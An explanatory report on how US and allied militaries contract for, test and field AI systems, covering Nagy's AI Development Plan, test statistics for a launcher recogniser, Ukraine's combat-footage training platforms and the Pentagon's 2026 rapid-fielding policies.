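In a US defence contract, the Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) sets out the documents and data the contractor must deliver. Each entry normally gives the content, format, due date and recipient. The buyer of a vehicle-recognition system could, for example, require a test report before every design review and a full set of labelled images with the final product.

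The contract has to cover both delivery of the data and the right to use them. A programme office might hold 50,000 labelled images but have no licence to pass them to another company to retrain the model. It might also have the licence but no copy of the images, because nobody listed them as a deliverable.

Programme offices often order a Software Development Plan, but Nagy notes that these plans have no common structure, and that earlier military standards for software documents were abandoned because they were too inflexible. He proposes a separate AI Development Plan with five documents that consist mostly of questions for the developer to answer.

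Nagy also wants the programme's sponsor and main contractor to agree on a dictionary of AI terms, and his own use of "underfitting" shows why they need one. He attributes it to too little training data. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, uses the more common definition, a model that cannot capture the structure of its data. A contractor could fix the problem Nagy describes by collecting more examples, but might need a more flexible model to fix the one Green describes.

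### The five documents

In the AI justification report, the developer first decides whether a function counts as AI. Under Nagy's criteria, it does if the developer built it from approximations or samples of data. That covers neural networks, decision trees based on experts' answers, and programs that estimate arrival times from an average speed. Patriot's written criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles would arguably count too, and its engineers might then have had to document how well those criteria represented the aircraft in the sky. But a programme that applied the definition literally would also have to write reports on a lot of routine software.

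The developer then explains why ordinary code would not be enough. If the developer already knows every possible input and the right output for each, there is no reason to train a model. In the report, the developer must also justify how much the software does without supervision. If neither a person nor conventional software can check its outputs, the developer must describe its weaknesses, its expected success rate and the source of its training data, and say whether an outsider will review them.

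In the best practices report, the developer describes how data reach the model, whether the examples cover every class, what happens when inputs fail and how an enemy could exploit the design. Nagy also recommends an interdependence analysis, in which the developer lists each function, says whether a person or a machine performs it, and checks whether the person and the machine can each observe, predict and direct what the other does. The developer then works through possible failures. Such an analysis might have revealed that Patriot launchers could fire if ordered to ready while in automatic mode.

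Many of the questions are too open to be useful in a contract. For example, a contractor could answer "How does your data curation approach avoid 'garbage in, garbage out'?" with a page of general assurances. The buyer should decide in advance which answers must include numbers.

The measurement report contains the alignment score and attribute ratios from the previous section, along with evidence that the data include enough noise. Nobody has shown that those scores predict field performance, so a buyer should use them to find gaps rather than as pass marks.

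The test and evaluation readiness report covers the test data. Someone must set aside a random sample before any developer uses it, and track every version of the model and its data. Version records help testers later trace faults, such as when an undocumented change to an interface makes a model treat a working input as missing.

A random sample has the same gaps as the collection it comes from, so the buyer also needs images from elsewhere. Nagy suggests using a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger, to record who has had access to the test data. This would make a leak harder to hide, but so would an ordinary access log that the contractor cannot edit.

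The missing and sparse class tables set targets that the developer later compares with actual results. For each class, they cover:

- how many data sources and attributes the model should expect
- what share of the training examples has each group of attributes
- how often the model should succeed with each group, or with a mix of groups
- how evenly the examples are spread across the classes

The success rates are the most useful part, because they limit how far performance may fall when inputs are lost. A buyer might require a tank recogniser to be right 95 percent of the time when it can see the turret and gun, and 80 percent when it can see only tracks and nearby vehicles. If the tolerance is 5 points and the recogniser scores 71 percent in the second case, the contractor has missed the target.

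Nagy wants roughly equal numbers of examples in each class. That helps a model learn rare classes, but a model trained on as many launchers as trucks will tend to overpredict launchers where trucks vastly outnumber them. Testers should therefore use realistic proportions, or adjust the results to match them.

### Fourteen tasks across five stages

The plan is part of a larger scheme based on level of rigor, an established practice in software safety. Engineers can often estimate how often a valve will fail, but they have no comparable method for most software. So under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety, they decide how much analysis and testing software needs based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that can launch a missile by itself needs the most analysis and testing.

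Nagy's version for AI has 14 tasks. The first nine make up the AI Development Plan.

| Task | Requirements | Architecture | Algorithm design | Coding | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function is AI | x | | | | |
| 2. Justify using AI | x | | | | |
| 3. Justify its autonomy | x | | | | |
| 4. Discuss best practices for development | x | x | | | x |
| 5. Run the Training Set Alignment Test | x | x | | x | |
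| 6. Calculate Source to Attribute Ratios | x | x | | x | |
| 7. Discuss how to produce the data | x | x | | x | |
| 8. Set aside test data | x | | | | x |
| 9. Fill in the missing and sparse class tables | x | | x | | x |
| 10. Make a confusion matrix | | | x | | x |
| 11. Plot performance at different thresholds | | | x | x | x |
| 12. Balance bias and variance | | | x | | |
| 13. Analyse subsystem hazards | | | x | x | x |
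| 14. Discuss best practices for the algorithm | | | x | x | x |

A confusion matrix counts how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others, such as a truck for a launcher. The plots in task 11 show how many more targets the model finds and how many more false alarms it raises as developers lower the score required to report a target. Developers balance bias and variance by looking for a model flexible enough to learn the pattern but not so flexible that it memorises the examples. They use the hazard analysis to trace how a fault in the model could hurt someone.

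Nagy recommends all 32 entries in the table for his highest level of confidence. Developers who skip the coding stage do 26 of them and reach the next level down. Two levels below that, he recommends 14 entries, all in requirements and testing. For the lowest level, he lists only tasks 1 to 4 in the requirements stage and no tests.

These levels measure effort. A developer could complete every task and discover that the model detects only a third of the launchers, so a programme at the highest level still has to check the results.

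*Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a Navy presentation that Nagy co-wrote, combines the tasks with AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. In a safety argument, each claim about a system rests on stated evidence and assumptions. This is more useful to a commander than a list of completed tasks. If the claim that a recogniser works in snow rests on tests at distances up to 3 kilometres, a commander who needs it at 5 kilometres can see that the evidence does not cover that distance.

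### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose a contract requires that the system "shall identify vehicles accurately." A contractor could claim to have met this requirement because the system identified parked trucks in clear pictures, and a buyer could reject the system because it missed one launcher. The following version, with illustrative numbers, gives both sides a requirement they can test.

| Part | Requirement |
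|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The system shall identify missile launchers in images from the drone's standard camera, by day and night, at up to 3 km, from any angle between side-on and overhead, in clear weather, rain and snow. |
| Error limits | In each kind of weather, it shall find at least 90% of launchers and label no more than 2% of other vehicles as launchers. An answer of "unknown" for a launcher counts as a miss. |
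| Confidence level | The contractor shall show that the system meets each limit with 95% statistical confidence, on independent scenes that the government has chosen and the contractor has not seen. |
| Degraded inputs | Blur, smoke or a dirty lens shall affect 30% of the scenes. Testers shall also report clean and degraded scenes separately. |
| Inputs outside the operating conditions | In fog, at longer range or with another camera, the system shall answer "unknown" in at least 90% of scenes and alert the operator within one second. |
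| Updates | The contractor shall not release a changed model until it has passed the test again. |

As calculated earlier, finding 29 out of 29 launchers is enough to show a detection rate of at least 90 percent at this confidence level. But a system that finds 95 percent of launchers would pass such a test only 23 percent of the time (0.95^29). If the testers use 200 launchers and allow 12 misses, that system would pass about 80 percent of the time, while a system that finds exactly 90 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time. For the false-alarm limit, the testers could use 1,000 other vehicles and allow 12 errors.

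Testing in three kinds of weather would bring the total to 600 launchers and 3,000 other vehicles. The system that finds 95 percent of launchers would pass all three launcher tests only about half the time (0.80^3), so the contractor should aim higher. A system that finds 97 percent would almost always pass. A buyer who cannot assemble 600 independent launcher scenes has to accept wider error limits or less confidence, and should state that choice in the contract too.

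The ratio of degraded inputs can decide whether a system meets the limit. A system that finds 98 percent of launchers in clean scenes and 70 percent in degraded ones would find about 95 percent overall if 10 percent of scenes were degraded. If 30 percent were degraded, it would find slightly less than 90 percent and no longer meet the limit. The contractor therefore has a reason to argue for a low ratio, so the buyer should set it before signing. Reporting clean and degraded results separately lets the buyer recalculate the overall rate if degraded scenes are more common in combat than expected.

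The requirement on inputs outside the operating conditions may be the hardest to meet. Nagy imagines showing a coffee cup to a model trained to recognise only cats and dogs. He expects its scores for both to fall below the thresholds, leaving the cup unidentified. An overconfident model, like the Air Force's target recogniser, might classify the cup as a cat. Testers need to try many kinds of unfamiliar input without telling the contractor which ones.

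### What became official

The Pentagon's training courses include parts of this approach, but its main safety standard apparently does not. MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012, and Green noted in October 2023 that it contained no guidance on AI. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an unofficial reference page, says that engineers must still assess hazards from AI under the standard, which leaves them to work out how.

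The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". According to Green, the draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its method for determining an AI function's criticality remained unfinished.

The Pentagon then set up a joint working group to reconsider the standard. By October 2024, the group's technical team had found 62 gaps, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The group still had to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government one, or replace parts of it. If it chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement, still cited 882E.

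Training has moved faster. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online course that draws on "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". The course teaches safety engineers, among other things, to identify evidence that a developer has completed the AI level-of-rigor tasks. The slides do not list those tasks, so it is unclear how many of Nagy's 14 are among them. An engineer who has taken the course knows what evidence to ask for, but the contractor may not be required to supply it.

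The Navy could also demand such evidence through its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which reviews weapon and combat systems during acquisition. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which paid for Nagy's research, provides the board's chair, and members come from the fleet, the Marine Corps and several Navy commands. The board could ask every programme with an AI function for the results of Nagy's tasks without waiting for a new standard. No public document appears to show that it has done so.

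### Britain's directive and a proposed readiness scale

Britain has gone further in making policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for the whole ministry. It covers object recognition, autonomous systems, software that develops courses of action, and language models that help with personnel work, but not public search engines or predictive text on phones. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests, by contrast, leaves out generative AI.

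UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each of the ministry's major organisations has also appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI. These officers can ask difficult questions, but a supplier has to answer only if the contract gives the ministry access to the evidence.

A related British notice comes closer to contract language. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that programmes explain how they will use a combination of hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, learning approaches and verification to demonstrate that an AI system does what its users asked for. The rewritten vehicle requirement covers performance and verification but not hazards or training data, so a British programme would probably need to add both.

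Browne and Bailey propose an AI readiness scale for the US military, modelled on its scale of technical maturity. A system would have to reach a minimum standard on five criteria:

- alignment: it pursues the commander's goals within legal and ethical limits
- justified confidence: tests support the claim that it works
- governance: someone monitors it, controls its versions and can shut it down
- data readiness: its training data suit the mission
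- human readiness: its users know how to work with it and when to doubt it

A drone's vision model trained only on summer images would get a low data rating for winter operations. In an emergency, commanders could still field a system with a shortfall, but they would know about it.

The scale could give a commander a useful summary, but it would work poorly as a contract term because Browne and Bailey leave the minimum standards to others. A clause requiring "high data readiness" would be as vague as one requiring accuracy. The buyer would have to define "high" for each mission and would end up writing requirements like those in the table.

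### Whether the documents cost too much time

Critics of such requirements have a strong case when models change often. A contractor that updated a model every month and repeated all 32 entries in Nagy's table each time would complete 384 entries a year, or 84 if it repeated only the testing stage. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that governance can add paperwork and slow approvals, and that formal processes can become box-ticking. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes the same problem in an Army safety office, where each initiative to deliver software faster challenges the established way of assessing it.

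Some officials would rather adapt existing rules than write new ones. SERC (2025), a report on a workshop for systems engineers, summarises a talk by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI. His office interprets how existing safety and cybersecurity requirements apply to AI, and has helped create a faster route for acquiring it. Adapting existing rules avoids another layer of documents, but it works less well where those rules don't cover training data.

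Nagy's plan also works poorly for some products because it assumes that developers can list a model's attributes and count them in the training data. Anthropic trained Claude on vast amounts of text before anyone connected it to Maven, and ranking that text by speed, altitude or shape would not make sense. Buyers of a general-purpose language model have to rely much more on tests of the finished product.

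Without any evidence requirements, however, the buyer depends on what the seller chooses to disclose. It may also be unclear who must check what, as it was with outdated records in Maven. A contract requirement for the software to flag such records, with a limit on how many it may miss, would have settled who was responsible.

The order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems is another reason for Central Command to own the test data. If it holds a set of documents and questions with known answers, it can test the replacement model on them and compare the results with Claude's. If only the supplier has tested Claude, Central Command has to start testing from scratch.

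The two sides disagree more about documents than about tests. A buyer could let the contractor change the model, the training data and most of the paperwork, as long as the buyer controls the test. The contract should still secure anything that nobody can recreate later, especially the test scenes, the results for each condition and a record of which version produced them.

### Contracts for continuing access

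In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Pentagon's research and engineering office advises programmes to involve testers from the start because developers refine models continually (OUSD(R&E), 2025). The Pentagon also wants testing to continue after fielding, and a contract can provide for that by giving the buyer continuing access.

Contracts can give the government several kinds of access, at very different prices. To retest a model, the government only needs to run it, so a company worried about its trade secrets could deliver a sealed copy to a government laboratory. Investigating a failure may require logs and information about the training data. To have another company retrain the model, the government may need the model's parameters, the data and a licence for both. It could negotiate a priced option for these at the start, while the contractor still has competitors, and pay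 only if it needs them. The military should keep the images from its own sensors in any case.

Retesting need not take long. The 3,600 scenes in the vehicle example would take an hour at one second each. If an enemy introduced a new decoy and troops needed an update that night, a commander could accept the update after a run on stored scenes, and testers could test it on new scenes within a month. The contractor should keep the previous version ready in case the update performs worse.

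An updated model can pass the same test as the old one and still be worse in some conditions. Suppose the old model missed 4 launchers each in clear weather, rain and snow, and the new one misses none in clear weather or rain but 12 in snow. Both miss 12 in total, so the new model passes, even though it misses three times as many launchers in snow. Testers should compare both versions on the same scenes and tell units about any condition in which the new one is worse.

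Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A model that finds exactly 90 percent of launchers has about a 3 percent chance of passing the launcher test in one kind of weather. If the contractor submits 20 versions that are no better, each tested on fresh scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 48 percent. Reusing the same scenes would not solve the problem, because developers can learn from each result what the test contains. The contract should limit the number of attempts or require a stricter result after each failure, and the government should keep adding new scenes. Those scenes are likely to be the most expensive part of the arrangement, and a military at peace has few chances to film enemy launchers under fire.

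## Ukraine's use of combat data to train and test AI

Ukraine has filmed Russian tanks, launchers and drones under fire since the full-scale invasion in February 2022, and in 2026 it began letting allied companies train AI on the footage. The government has published far more about the size of this archive than about whether AI trained on it works better in combat.

### What Ukraine collects and labels

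Most of the footage comes from drones and reaches the archive through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The German broadcaster DW puts the total at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added daily. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) reports that an American analyst had already estimated two million hours for late 2024, so the total is probably higher now.

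Developers also need someone to mark the targets in the images used to train a recogniser. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes Avengers Labs, a training platform built on 5 million labelled frames. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft, including the Shahed drones Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities.

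The 5 million items are frames, though some press summaries call them videos, which would make the collection vastly larger. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 46 hours of video. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, they come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would supply 100 frames on average. Frames from the same flight are not independent, so the collection would be closer to 50,000 independent examples than to 5 million.

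A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, opened on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). It runs on Palantir's software and holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. Its main purpose is to help developers build drones that intercept Shaheds. The images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

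### Who may use the data

Ukraine had shared some combat data with allies before 2026. Under a three-year pact, it agreed to send data to British drone factories, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. On 12 March 2026, the cabinet approved a project that lets partners train models on combat data, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

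Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs in August. The British defence ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

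Applicants to Avengers Labs must have no Russian owners or managers, own no business in Russia, be free of sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. British companies must also pass Ukrainian export-control checks. The data are free, but companies must give Ukraine's forces licences for any software they develop using the data, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a November New York Times report.

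Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays their release to protect soldiers. Companies train their models inside a closed computing environment and cannot watch or download the footage. They can select categories, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, so a developer could check whether the training data include enough winter scenes. But without seeing the images, a developer will find it much harder to discover why a model mistakes a barn for a launcher, or whether the image was mislabeled.

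### How a recorded flight leads to a new model

The feedback loop has five steps, which do not all narrow the same gap.

| Step | What happens | Gap it can narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A drone films its mission and the video enters the archive | Between test and combat performance |
| Labelling | People mark the targets and record what happened to them | Between test and combat performance |
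| Retraining | A company trains a new version and counts its false alarms and missed targets | Between test and combat performance |
| Trial | Units use the new version in combat | Both |
| Return of results | Developers learn where it failed | Between test and combat performance; also between reliability and reliance, if crews see the results |

Ukraine tries out weapons in combat through a framework called Test in Ukraine, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes as a companion to Avengers Labs. Manufacturers will be able to follow their drones through a dashboard, according to razomua.media's *Brave1 Dataroom*.

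A trial can also help crews learn when to doubt the software, but the ministry's announcements do not mention measuring whether they do.

Speed also matters, because drone designs in this war reportedly change every six weeks. The ministry has not said how long the security delay is. If it took four weeks, labelling and retraining took three, and the trial took another three, the new model would reach most units ten weeks after the footage was shot. By then, the enemy's designs would probably have changed at least once.

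Retraining can also preserve a model's mistakes when the current model labels the targets and people correct its work to save time. If the model misses 30 of every 100 vehicles and the reviewers overlook 20 of those 30, the next version will learn from 80 correct labels and 20 vehicles marked as background. Some frames therefore need labels from people who have not seen the model's output.

A model retrained on summer footage may also get worse in snow, so developers should keep last winter's scenes in every test.

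### Whether AI has improved results at the front

*Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reports that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is beyond radio range. AI guidance that lets a drone follow a target without a pilot might prevent some of these failures. But the figure covers drone failures in general, so it doesn't show how much AI helps.

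The most prominent official figure is the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry also says the system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The claim appears to date from 10 August 2026, when, according to Janes, the ministry announced that it had used the platform to train a detection system. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate, a test method or a comparison with human observers.

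The phrase "all enemy targets" is also doubtful, because nobody has a complete list of what was in the videos. If 1,000 vehicles were present, people found 800, and the AI found 560 of those 800, it would score 70 percent. Its true detection rate could be anywhere from 56 percent, if it found none of the other 200, to 76 percent, if it found them all.

Companies' claims are harder to interpret. One developer told The New York Times that false positives were below 5 percent during training. This figure comes from a company that sells the system, and it describes training, not combat. It could also mean either that 5 percent of the system's alarms are false or that the system raises an alarm on 5 percent of images without a target. For example, a model might scan 10,000 images, 100 of which show a target, and detect 70 of the targets. Under the first meaning, nearly all of its alarms are correct.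 Under the second, it raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 empty images, and only about 12 percent of its alarms are correct. A drone that picks its own targets could be fairly safe in the first case but would be extremely dangerous in the second.

Another developer says its technology can automate 95 percent of the process of intercepting a drone. That figure measures the extent of automation, so it doesn't show how often the interceptor hits its target.

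The evidence from users is mostly anecdotal. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his unit could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without AI guidance (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*). He may well be right about that strike, but one memorable success does not show how many similar attempts failed.

Independent researchers have been more cautious. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that autonomy, in the sense of pursuing goals with little supervision in unpredictable conditions, was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the AI was not good enough. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle,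 then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Both assessments are older than Avengers Labs' opening to companies, and the technology has since advanced. Russia and Ukraine have each used a small number of fully autonomous attack drones, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, another summary of the New York Times report. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target. Three products developed on Avengers Labs were in combat use by September 2026, LB.ua reported in *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), citing the ministry. Their use shows that the platform produces usable software, but LB.ua gives no hit rates for them.

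Some of the people promoting the technology also stand to profit from it. Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw Avengers Labs as defence minister, has since left the post and set up a fund to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield. Alex Karp, who heads Palantir, is among the investors.

Ukraine could run a simple trial to determine whether AI guidance makes drones hit more often. Units would fit an AI guidance module to a randomly chosen half of a batch of otherwise identical drones and record the result of every launch, including those where the drone vanished. If ordinary drones hit 10 percent of the time and AI raised this to 20 percent, about 200 launches in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ukrainian drones made around 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, or more than 2,200 a day, so a trial of 400 launches would be small. Crews should not choose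 which drone to use for which target, because they might save the AI for the hardest shots or the easiest ones.

### Flights that are missing from the archive

A drone that loses its radio link stops sending video, so the archive overrepresents flights that kept their link. Suppose 1,000 attack drones take off, and 800 lose their link to jamming or distance and miss. Of the other 200, 100 hit their targets. The true hit rate is 10 percent, but the rate calculated from only the complete recordings would be 50 percent.

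The gap affects training as well as statistics. In one common use of AI, an operator selects a target and the drone steers itself during the final approach. The software is most valuable when jamming cuts the link during that approach, but the archive is most likely to lack video of those seconds. Drones guided through a fibre-optic cable can fill part of the gap because they keep transmitting through radio jamming, but only with footage from places that a cable can reach.

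Crews also decide what to film. They fly less in bad weather, and nobody labels a hidden vehicle that no one noticed. A model may therefore learn to find the kinds of targets that people already find.

Even a complete recording may have the wrong label. An exploding drone's camera cuts out on impact, so another drone has to film the damage. From above, a burning decoy can look much like a burning tank, and Mex's target was only "what appeared to be" one. If 10 percent of the objects labeled as tanks in a dataset are decoys, a model that calls every one of those objects a tank will get a perfect score. Macaulay describes the 820,000 strikes as verified without explaining how. Ukraine could estimate the error rate by having independent analysts check a random sample of strikes against later images from other sources.

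### Using the data in another war

The archive's footage covers four seasons, day and night, and vehicles that swerve or carry improvised armour. Samuel Bendett, the analyst who estimated the archive's size, argues that "nothing is more varied" than hundreds of years' worth of footage from the world's most active battlefield. But another million hours of footage from Ukraine would add few examples of targets that a different war might involve, such as Chinese landing ships.

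Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, likewise told The New York Times that the data may be less effective in wars with different weapons and equipment, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). A model trained on the cheap cameras of small drones may also do badly with images from a high-flying aircraft, much as the US Air Force's target recogniser failed when testers changed the sensor and the angle.

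A little evidence suggests that the tools can work outside Ukraine. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* quotes a Ukrainian officer who took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia and said that vehicles kept appearing on DELTA's screen and AI helped to spot them quickly. However, Estonia's climate and landscape are similar to Ukraine's, and one officer's impression does not give an accuracy rate.

Britain will soon be able to study a harder case, one of its first projects with Ukraine, in which a system uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* says the first installation will protect a defence site from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence. People near a British base move differently from soldiers at the front, and dog walkers far outnumber intruders. The system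 could detect intruders well and still exhaust the guards with false alarms, so Britain needs to test it at the site before relying on it.

An ally also has to keep its data current. A model trained in 2026 would be relying on four-year-old examples in a war that began in 2030, and the supply of new footage will stop when the fighting in Ukraine does.

### Whether simulations and test ranges are better

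Supporters of combat data can argue that the alternatives have worse flaws. Simulations contain only what their programmers thought to include, and Macaulay notes that sophisticated Western drones can fail when they face jamming and unpredictable local conditions. On a peacetime range, the targets are often the army's own vehicles, and nobody's life depends on fooling the drone. Ukraine's archive has many gaps, but it includes real drivers trying to escape and equipment that designers outside Russia had not imagined.

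That reply is convincing for training, because a model can learn from an unrepresentative collection as long as it contains enough examples of the important conditions. It is much weaker for measuring reliability, because a tester needs to know what was in each scene and what happened on every attempt. A test range can provide both. If testers place 100 real vehicles and 100 decoys in a forest, they know what all 200 objects are and can count the drones that never came back.

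The two kinds of evidence work best together. Testers can use combat footage to choose which jammers, decoys and evasive manoeuvres to reproduce on the range, then measure how often a model copes with them. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine allows for this combination. It is not legally binding, but it covers synthetic data and joint assurance as well as access to combat data. An ally that relied only on the combat archive would not know how often to trust its model.

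## The Pentagon's rapid fielding of AI and its capacity to test it

The Pentagon has ranges where it could run such tests, but since January 2026 its leaders have put speed first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo he signed on 9 January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Imperfect alignment here means that a model may not do what its users intend.

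### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, to get the newest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon will use a vendor's ability to meet that schedule as a main criterion when buying models. The memo does not forbid testing during the 30 days, and testers who already had several thousand questions with known answers could run them all in a day or two. But 30 days is too short to design a live exercise, recruit crews and analyse the results.

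He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approvals. In remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The board could presumably waive the rule that operational testers of AI need an independent test set, since that rule comes from a Pentagon manual. It is unclear whether the board has waived any test rules.

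Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show that the approach works. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil offers commercial language models to the Pentagon's three million personnel. Project leaders report each month on how quickly they deploy new capabilities. Future funding depends mainly on the systems' usage and "mission impact". Usage is easy to count, but measuring impact requires a proper comparison, so managers may well concentrate on usage.

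### The July demonstrations

Users were supposed to demonstrate the seven projects by 9 July. War on the Rocks reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

However, at least two of them had visibly moved forward. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in June and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that GenAI.mil has up to 2 million users a week, and that about 80,000 people across the department used AI before its launch (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). But neither a launch nor a user count shows that a tool improves a mission, which the demonstrations were meant to show.

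No results appear to have become public by early December. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that early results had in some cases fallen short of the hype. By then the Pentagon was also planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to begin operating by October 2027. The deadlines in the Pentagon's latest memo, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

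### The rules that still apply

The board cannot waive the federal law that requires a major weapon programme to complete initial operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate production. Simulation alone does not meet this requirement. Congress wrote the law with aircraft and missiles in mind. It may never apply to a language model that the Pentagon rents as a service, because the model has no production line.

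Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sets out the senior reviews described earlier. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop".

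Those reviews may be less of an obstacle than they seem. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the process for urgent military need. A provision apparently from the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to give notice of these waivers.

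The directive also doesn't cover software like Maven, as long as a person approves each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, software like Maven might need a senior review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for clearer definitions.

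The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against any revision that shortens testing.

The fiscal 2026 act also told the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, and gave it another year to write a common method for doing so. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning parts of the directive into law, which would put them beyond the board's reach. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, that the weapon record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and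 near misses (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that Congress would receive details of the Pentagon's AI safety tests. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon.

Another part of the Senate draft would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority. A command whose success depends on fielding robots would then help decide whether they were ready. In October it was uncertain whether the provision would be in the final act, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

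### A smaller office for operational testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' operational tests and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut roughly in half within seven days, according to War on the Rocks. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery.

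The services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller oversight office does not necessarily mean fewer trials. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, and part of the office's job is to notice when a trial is too easy. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Liang reports that it would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's latest budget request. The Senate committee, however, wants the office to make sure that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt.

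In practice, assurance of generative AI has fallen to the Responsible AI Office, which began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026. It then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

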